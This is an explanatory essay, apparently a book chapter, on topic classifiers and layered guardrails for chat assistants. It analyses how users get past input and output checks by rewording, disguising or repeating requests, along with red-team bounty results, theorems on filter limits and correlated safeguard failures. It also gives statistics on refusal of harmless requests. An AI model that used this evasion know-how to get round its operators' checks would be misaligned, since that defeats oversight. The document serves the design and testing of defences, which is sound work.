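Real attempts aren't independent. If an input check always gives the same text the same verdict, a user whose request is blocked has to reword it. Repeating the same request can get past an output check, because the generator usually writes something different each time. Some goals may also be impossible to achieve. If half of users want something that succeeds 2% of the time and the other half want something that never succeeds, the average success rate per request is still 1%, but only 49% of users succeed within 200 requests. However, people learn from their failures, so s can rise with each attempt.

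### Rate limits and account monitoring

To keep the chance of any success below δ, an operator can allow at most

n = ln(1 − δ) / ln(1 − s)

requests. With δ = 10%, this is 10 requests when s is 1% and 105 when s is 0.1%. A shopping assistant can't limit its customers to ten questions, and a daily limit only spreads the attempts over more days.

Counting rejections works better, because someone searching for a weakness is rejected far more often than a customer is. If the operator pauses an account after five rejections in a day, a user whose requests each have a 1% chance of getting an off-topic answer has a 4.9% chance of succeeding before the pause. A customer who sends 20 ordinary requests that day, each with a 2% chance of a false rejection, has about one chance in 26,000 of being paused.

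The customer's figure is too optimistic because false rejections cluster. Someone whose legitimate question the classifier rejects will probably rephrase it and be rejected again. After five rejections, a short delay or a transfer to a human agent is therefore better than a ban.

The classifier's rejections also don't include every failed attempt. In the earlier example, 99 of 100 disguised requests fail. The input check rejects 80, the output check rejects 9, and the generator declines 10. The output check should accept those 10 refusals as permitted text, so the operator has to count them separately.

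A determined user can open more accounts. Forty accounts with five attempts each allow 200 attempts, which brings the chance of getting an off-topic answer back to 87%. Requiring a sign-in or a past purchase makes this harder, but many shops let anyone use the chat without an account. In that case, the operator can limit attempts by device or network address, but users can change these more easily.

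Counting rejected answers detects users who are looking for a way past the classifier, but not those who have already found one, because their answers are accepted. The operator therefore also has to check accepted traffic. It should investigate accounts that regularly receive 2,000-token answers from a shopping assistant, as well as sudden rises in similar requests across many accounts, which may mean that someone has published a method.

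### Uber's adversarial test

Uber's guardrail detected 97.0% of adversarial messages and 93.5% of off-topic ones with its revised allowlist. With only a general description of the assistant, it still detected 92.6% of the adversarial messages. Pal and colleagues conclude that overt attacks are easier to detect. A well-written off-topic request gives the classifier fewer clues, and a user who wants an off-topic answer may not need to write anything that looks like an attack.

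If each message of a given type had the same independent chance of passing the classifier, a user would have a 50% chance of getting at least one through after 23 adversarial messages or about 11 off-topic ones, though the generator would still have to comply with the request.

The 97.0% may overstate the guardrail's performance, because nobody studied its rejections and tried again. Most of the attacks came from fixed templates, which the team used partly because the language model it had chosen to write test messages refused to write attacks. The test also provides little evidence about freeloaders, because only 33 of the 257 template attacks on the user's side tried to override the assistant's instructions. The others mostly tried to obtain private data, redirect money or change account settings. In a separate comparison of models, the model Uber chose let through 15% of generic adversarial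 messages, so the result depends heavily on the test set.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested their system against people who could adapt. The system stops a general assistant from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its parts are similar to those of a shopping assistant's topic check, but it blocks a few subjects and permits the rest, while the topic check does the reverse.

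A linear probe monitors every exchange while the generator writes. It takes the hidden states h that the generator has already computed for a token, multiplies them by learned weights w, and turns the result into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

where b is a learned constant and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The system averages the probe's scores over recent tokens, so that one odd token doesn't trigger it. If the average is high enough, a fine-tuned language model examines the exchange too, and the system decides on a weighted combination of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the model. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to this second stage.

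The probe needs roughly 20,000 times less computation per token than even a small language model with 4 billion parameters. It tends to make different mistakes from the fine-tuned model. Two fine-tuned models agreed more closely, and combining them helped less than combining one with the probe. An operator who wants a second classifier to catch the first one's misses should therefore prefer one that uses different information. Like TopicScope, a probe won't work with most rented models.

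Anthropic tested four versions of the system by paying people to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production requests refused |
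|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No method worked on all eight questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation, compared with 23.7% for the first system the company published.

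The final version had one vulnerability, which is too few to estimate its rate precisely. The true rate could be five times higher, which would make the final version no better than the separate checks. The three newer versions together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the separate checks, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. This supports judging the response together with the request, but other differences may also explain part of the gap. The exchange classifier was a larger model than the output classifier it replaced, and the questions and payments changed between some of the tests.

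The figures also depend on who is attacking. Experts outside the paid programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find methods that worked against the third version on all the questions.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, 87% lower than the 0.38% of the first published system. The paper defines it as the share of all production queries refused, which includes any that deserved refusal. The rate is about 32% lower than that of the version with separate checks in the table. Few topic checks could match 0.05%, because shoppers often ask about recipes and programming courses, while ordinary users seldom ask anything close to weapons design.

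Someone seeking off-topic answers from a shopping assistant also has an easier task than Anthropic's testers, who had to find one method that worked on most of eight questions. Such a user may want only one answer to one question. The table's rates, all below 0.002% per attempt, are therefore far lower than the chance of obtaining a single forbidden answer.

### Topic blocks in Anthropic's 2026 models

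Anthropic has since applied classifiers to much broader subjects. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the system sent requests on some topics, including parts of cybersecurity, to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and affected some harmless requests. If cost is the main worry, an operator could similarly pass off-topic requests to a cheap model instead of refusing them.

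Amazon researchers soon found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after 19 days and Anthropic released a retrained classifier. The new classifier blocks the researchers' method in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Government testers called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Still, if each request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a user who tried 200 times would probably succeed at least once. The failures may instead come from a few particular requests, and the published figure doesn't show which is the case.

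Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with a wide margin in biology, blocking almost all requests, including many that were almost certainly harmless. This makes disguise harder, because a forbidden request has to look much more innocent to pass the classifier. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules with more detailed exceptions and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology requests going to the weaker model, but gives no figure for how well the narrower classifier resists attack.

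For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic again chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable. Its *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a way past the safeguards in the most serious category, but acknowledges that the classifiers will still block some harmless uses. Fable 5.2, the current version, still has strong safeguards in both subjects.

### What theory rules out

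Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some generators can't be protected by any input filter that runs much faster than they do. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which let anyone encrypt a message quickly but require a long computation to open it. A generator with enough time can open the message and follow the request inside, but a faster filter can't open it and so can't distinguish it from an innocent one.

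The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe, and that the filter cannot access the generator's internals. It also assumes a generator built to solve these puzzles, unlike ordinary assistants. It shows that no fast filter works for every possible generator, but a filter may still protect a particular shopping assistant. The theorem does not apply to Anthropic's probe, because the probe reads the generator's hidden states.

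Ball and colleagues have a similar result for output checks that holds even if the filter runs longer than the generator. It applies when the harm in a response is hard to detect, as in a business plan that subtly disadvantages certain customers. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. A Python function from a shopping assistant is usually easy to recognize as off-topic, so this result matters less for topic checks than for safety checks.

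Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, examine when a classifier can be perfect, meaning that it blocks every forbidden text and accepts every permitted one. If the generator can write any finite text, a perfect classifier exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden. If a rule has no such algorithm, every classifier errs on infinitely many texts. Otherwise, a programmer could correct a classifier's finitely many errors, and the corrected classifier would be such an algorithm.

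An algorithm can always decide whether a response contains a banned phrase, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it would ever take some harmful action. Whether an algorithm can decide if a response is on topic depends on how the operator defines the topic. The theorem also doesn't apply when responses have a maximum length, as they do in most products. The number of possible responses is then finite, so a perfect classifier exists in principle, although nobody may know how to build it.

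Nor does the theorem limit how low the average error can be. For any distribution of responses, some finite list covers nearly all the probability. A classifier that accepted only the permitted texts on that list would never accept a forbidden one and would rarely reject a good one. But a low average error doesn't protect against someone who picks the exceptions. If a share α of uses are attacks, each succeeding with probability σ and causing a loss of at least λ, the average loss per use is at least

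α × σ × λ

however well the classifier does on ordinary traffic.

### Making attacks expensive

Defenders can argue that a topic check only needs to make off-topic answers more trouble to get than they are worth. This argument is persuasive in the case of freeloaders. At the $40 per million output tokens listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a 2,000-token program is worth 8 cents. A freeloader with a 1% success rate would have to send about 100 requests to get it, and could get it elsewhere with far less effort.

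The operator also pays for failed attempts, however. In the earlier example, the generator writes ten programs for every one that reaches the user, at a total cost of 80 cents. A freeloader would give up, but a vandal who wants to run up the bill might not. This is another reason to limit repeated failures and to stop an off-topic response early.

The reply is weaker when people share their methods. If a method takes 30 hours to find and 1,000 people then use it, the effort averages less than two minutes per person. Emde and colleagues point out that some attacks work when added to many different requests, which makes them especially easy to share. The operator then has to notice the method and retrain the classifier before the method spreads far. Anthropic now runs a programme for researchers to report ways past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards.

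Anthropic argues for grading bypasses by severity, since some allow only minor misbehaviour while others allow a wide range of harmful outputs. It hardly matters if a user spends an afternoon getting a shopping assistant to write one poem, but it does matter if users have a short, reusable method for getting it to write any program. Making attacks harder is not enough protection against wrong answers about drug doses, because a single one could do serious harm however long it took to obtain.

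## A separate classifier compared with a model trained to refuse

If a generator declined every off-topic request by itself, a domain classifier would have nothing to catch. Developers can try to get close to that by writing the topic boundary into the system prompt, fine-tuning the generator to decline, or altering its internal representations of off-topic requests.

Instructions in the system prompt take almost no effort to add and take effect immediately. They also let the generator use its understanding of the conversation to answer the permitted part of a mixed request, whereas a classifier's veto blocks the whole request. Fine-tuning the generator to refuse off-topic requests requires no second model at run time, and the same training can improve its permitted answers.

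Altering representations may work better on requests unlike those in the training data. In the best-known method, circuit breakers, developers retrain the generator so that its hidden states h′(x) stay near the original states h(x) for permitted requests and become unrelated to them for off-topic ones. Training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

Permitted requests: ‖h(x) − h′(x)‖²

Off-topic requests: max(0, cos(h(x), h′(x)))

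When the cosine reaches zero, the generator can no longer write a sensible answer and often repeats a few words, so the operator has to detect this and send a refusal instead.

The best argument for a separate classifier is that it can block a response even after a user's prompt has caused the generator to write it. An operator can also measure the classifier's errors and adjust its threshold without changing the generator.

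### How well instructions work

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well instructions alone keep a model on topic. They wrote system prompts for 21 agents, including a bank assistant and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed permitted and forbidden behaviour, gave examples and supplied a refusal message. ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 permitted questions per agent, and three annotators checked them. For off-topic questions, the researchers took 3,351 multiple-choice exam questions and had a Llama model disguise each one as part of the agent's usual business. They tested 20 open-weight models in English, Chinese and Hindi, and six closed models in English only. The table gives some of the English results.

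| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.1% | 83.7% | 27.8% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
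| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Most open models recognised a plain exam question but answered it once it was disguised. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on all three measures, so in 2025 a good system prompt was enough for most requests if the operator paid for a top model. It was not enough to stop a determined user, since Lei and colleagues got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question by disguising it further.

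The results also varied by language. Qwen-3 235B refused more disguised questions in Chinese (39.6%) and Hindi (61.6%) than in English. The researchers had translated these questions from English, which may have weakened the disguise. Mistral 24B accepted only 49.0% of permitted questions in Hindi.

An HR assistant built on Llama 3.3 normally refused 68.9% of disguised questions, but it refused only 2.8% after it had answered one earlier in the conversation. A classifier that reads each message separately isn't affected by earlier answers, but it also can't use the rest of the conversation as context, which would be useful.

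Lei and colleagues tested two instructions, each added to the end of the user's message. The first was to forget the preceding text, focus on the system prompt and then respond. It raised Llama 3.3's refusal of disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4% and barely changed its acceptance of permitted ones. But acceptance fell from 73.7% to 37.1% for Gemma and from 96.7% to 56.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The second instruction, to reduce the question to its simplest form before responding, raised Llama's refusal rate only to 37.1%. Either instruction raised GPT-5's refusal rate by 10 or 11 percentage points, and the model still accepted over 98% of permitted questions. An operator can try both in an afternoon, but needs to test them on the model the product uses and in every language it supports.

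A small model may be able to identify an off-topic request and still answer it. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 25.5% of the plain exam questions. In *PVDetector* (2026), an agent built on the same model refused 84% of off-topic queries from one collection and 99% from another, and accepted 99.6% of permitted ones. Its prompt required every response to begin with "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the model would answer. The agents and system prompts also differed, but the difference in refusal rates suggests that requiring an explicit decision, as a prompted classifier does, helps a small model refuse off-topic requests.

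### Models from 2026

In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put the rules of 30 invented companies into system prompts. The five models they tested on requests involving one rule made errors 2 to 4% of the time, while nine models tested on requests involving several rules had error rates of 16% to 49%.

About 40% of those harder requests tested whether a chatbot could answer the permitted part and leave out the rest. For example, a company might let its chatbot describe products but not give personal medical advice, and a customer with diabetes might ask which lunch to choose. A chatbot could make an error by including forbidden content or by withholding permitted content. GPT-5.5 made errors on 13% of these requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 21% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 46%.

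The researchers chose these requests to be difficult, so the rates don't describe ordinary traffic. However, mixed requests are common, and 47.6% of 1,000 real messages to deployed chatbots involved more than one rule. The automatic judge also missed 30% of the errors that people found in a sample, so the true rates on the test are probably higher. Newer models have replaced the leading ones tested and may do better.

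Studies of limits on what agents may do, rather than what they may discuss, have mixed results. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that three agents made no out-of-scope changes once each request stated its scope. In *ScopeBench* (2026), eight models kept to stated limits between 34% and 87% of the time when their goals conflicted with those limits.

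Current models seem good at following one clear rule but much less reliable at combining several. A domain classifier helps only partly with combining rules, because blocking a response that contains medical advice also withholds any product information in it.

### Training the generator to decline

Sreedhar and colleagues built an early dataset for this purpose. A language model wrote 1,080 conversations in nine fields, including health, travel and banking, and added five off-topic messages to each. In the training data, the reply to every off-topic message was a fixed refusal. The researchers held out the banking conversations for testing.

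Before this training, a model with 43 billion parameters declined 10% of the off-topic messages that the two experts had written for the banking assistant. Afterwards it declined 75% or 95%, depending on which language model had written the training conversations. The version that declined 95% also declined about 3% of on-topic messages, compared with 0.5% for the other. GPT-4 Turbo, given only the instructions, declined 53% of the off-topic messages. The expert test has only 100 off-topic messages, but the result is encouraging because the model had never trained on banking and had learned to follow whatever boundary its system prompt set.

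Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, instead trained a separate version of the model for each boundary. The IBM researchers compared six approaches on models from three families, with seven or eight billion parameters in the main tests. They drew most of the requests from a large public collection of language tasks. In one experiment, Mistral 7B was allowed to handle six kinds of classification and writing task, such as summarising and judging sentiment, and learned to refuse requests to do mathematics or run simple programs. They then tested it on question answering and general requests such as recipes, two kinds of request that this training had not included.

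| Method | Permitted requests rejected | Familiar off-topic tasks refused | Unfamiliar off-topic tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Direct preference optimization | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Classifier on internal states | 19% | 100% | 91% |

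The classifier is a small network that reads the generator's hidden states, averaged over the request, and accepts or rejects the request before the generator answers. It caught more unfamiliar requests than the other methods did, but it also rejected nearly a fifth of permitted ones. When the researchers swapped the permitted and refused tasks, it rejected only 4% of permitted requests and caught 93% of unfamiliar ones, so the classifier doesn't always have a high false rejection rate.

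Fine-tuning did worst on unfamiliar tasks, probably because the model had been trained to refuse only two kinds of task. When the tasks were swapped, the model was trained to refuse six kinds, and it refused 52% of the unfamiliar requests. The swap also changed the permitted tasks, but fine-tuning also improved in the researchers' other tests as the refused examples became more varied. Its clearest advantage was in the quality of answers to permitted requests, where the average score rose from 0.25 with the system prompt alone to 0.46.

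Mistral 7B is a small model from 2023, so the 42% result for its system prompt is a poor guide to how current language models would perform. The finding about varied examples is more likely to hold for newer models because it concerns how fine-tuning generalises.

In the forum post *Scoping LLMs*, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues tried to restrict two even smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, to science and mathematics questions. Prompts either did nothing or made all answers worse. A classifier on the models' internal states cut accuracy on other subjects to 5% or less, but accuracy on permitted questions also fell, by 6.5% for the larger model and 18% for the smaller. They measured correct answers, not refusals, so a method could appear to work by making the model answer off-topic questions wrongly, which is worse than answering them correctly.

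### Whether two safeguards fail together

Operators can combine a well-instructed generator with a domain classifier, usually on the argument that each fails rarely and on different requests. The benefit depends on how much their failures overlap. If each fails on 5% of off-topic requests, independently of the other, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If they fail on exactly the same requests, both fail on 5%, and the second safeguard adds nothing.

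The first premise, that each safeguard rarely fails, holds when the generator is good and off-topic requests are undisguised. When the requests were disguised, the open models in Lei and colleagues' study failed 71% of the time on average.

For the second premise, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the failure rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between failures is ρ, then

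P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

With 5% each, a correlation of 0.3 raises the combined rate to about 1.7%, nearly seven times the independent figure.

Failures can be correlated even if the safeguards work in unrelated ways, because some requests are hard for both. Suppose 90% of off-topic requests are plain and each safeguard fails on 1% of them, while the other 10% are disguised and each fails on 41%. Each safeguard then fails on 5% overall:

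0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05

Even if the failures are independent within each group, both safeguards fail on

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 0.017

or 1.7% again. Alotaibi and Ahmed found this kind of pattern among seven safeguards against harmful requests. The safeguards did not fail independently, and differences in how easily the model complied with each request explained most of the association between them.

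Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards fail together, using 560 actions by AI agents that should have been blocked. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. 5.2% were missed by both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Pairing judges from different companies brought no clear advantage. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but combining the rules with one of the Claude judges reduced the misses to 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

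That last result is based on seven shared misses, and Yang concludes only that the test detected no correlation. The developers had also tuned the rules on many of the same actions. Still, the contrast between the pairs is large. It is consistent with the results of Cunningham and colleagues, whose probe complemented a fine-tuned classifier even though both had learned from the same kind of data.

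None of these studies tested a generator's own refusals alongside a topic classifier. If the classifier is a prompted language model that reads the same request and the same description of the boundary, the classifier and generator probably resemble the two judges more than the judge and the rules. At the two judges' correlation of about 0.43, safeguards that each fail on 5% of off-topic requests would both fail on about 2.3% of them, which is still less than half the rate of either alone. A classifier that reads only the response, or the generator's hidden states, may do better because it uses different information.

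A more accurate classifier does not necessarily add more protection. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth, but every three-judge combination had already caught everything the new rules caught. An operator should therefore collect the off-topic requests that the generator answers and count how many of those responses the classifier rejects. This takes a large test set, because if the combined failure rate is 0.25%, a thousand off-topic requests would produce only two or three failures on average.

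### Combined false rejections

If the generator wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests and the classifier wrongly rejects 5%, users lose answers to between 5% and 10% of legitimate requests, or 9.75% if the errors are independent. The more these errors overlap, the fewer legitimate requests are blocked. But the two safeguards can miss the same off-topic outputs without wrongly blocking the same legitimate requests, so the operator has to measure both kinds of overlap.

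Some combinations of safeguards refuse more harmless requests than their separate results suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the seven safeguards' separate results to predict that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. These rates are high partly because the test requests were chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals. The full set probably refused more than predicted because some safeguards rewrite the request or change how the model responds, which affects the safeguards that follow.

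In the IBM study's tests on mathematics and programming, fine-tuning rejected none of the permitted requests and circuit breakers rejected 16%, but applying one after the other rejected 26%. The second round of training had changed the model that the first produced. A domain classifier that only accepts or rejects leaves the generator unchanged, so the combined false rejection rate cannot exceed the sum of the two separate rates.

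### Maintenance

The approaches also differ in how much work they need after launch.

| Approach | When the product gains a subject | When the operator changes generators |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Edit the prompt | Retest the prompt |
| Fine-tuned generator | Retrain, unless it has learned to follow any stated boundary | Fine-tune the new generator |
| Circuit breakers | Retrain | Retrain and search for new settings |
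| Classifier that reads text | Edit its written boundary or retrain it | Keep it, but retest its threshold |
| Classifier on internal states | Retrain | Retrain |

Fine-tuning does not always need much data. Yunis and colleagues found that most of their methods worked with as few as 128 examples. Circuit breakers were much harder to maintain, because the best settings differed between models and small changes in the length of training could greatly change the results. Operators who rent their generator can usually use only a system prompt, a classifier that reads text, or both.

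A classifier that reads text lets an operator switch to a better generator without training a new topic check. If users find a way past the classifier, the operator can retrain it without risking the quality of the generator's answers. But the operator also has to update the classifier as the product changes. Yang's rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a field they had not been written for, compared with about 6% elsewhere.

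An outdated topic boundary also causes false rejections. Suppose a bank starts selling insurance, and insurance soon accounts for 10% of legitimate questions. The operator updates the system prompt but not the classifier, which rejects 80% of the insurance questions and 2% of the others. The overall false rejection rate rises from 2% to 9.8%, even though the generator answers correctly. Writing the system prompt and the classifier's allowlist from a single product description would prevent this, but any mistake in that description would then affect both safeguards.
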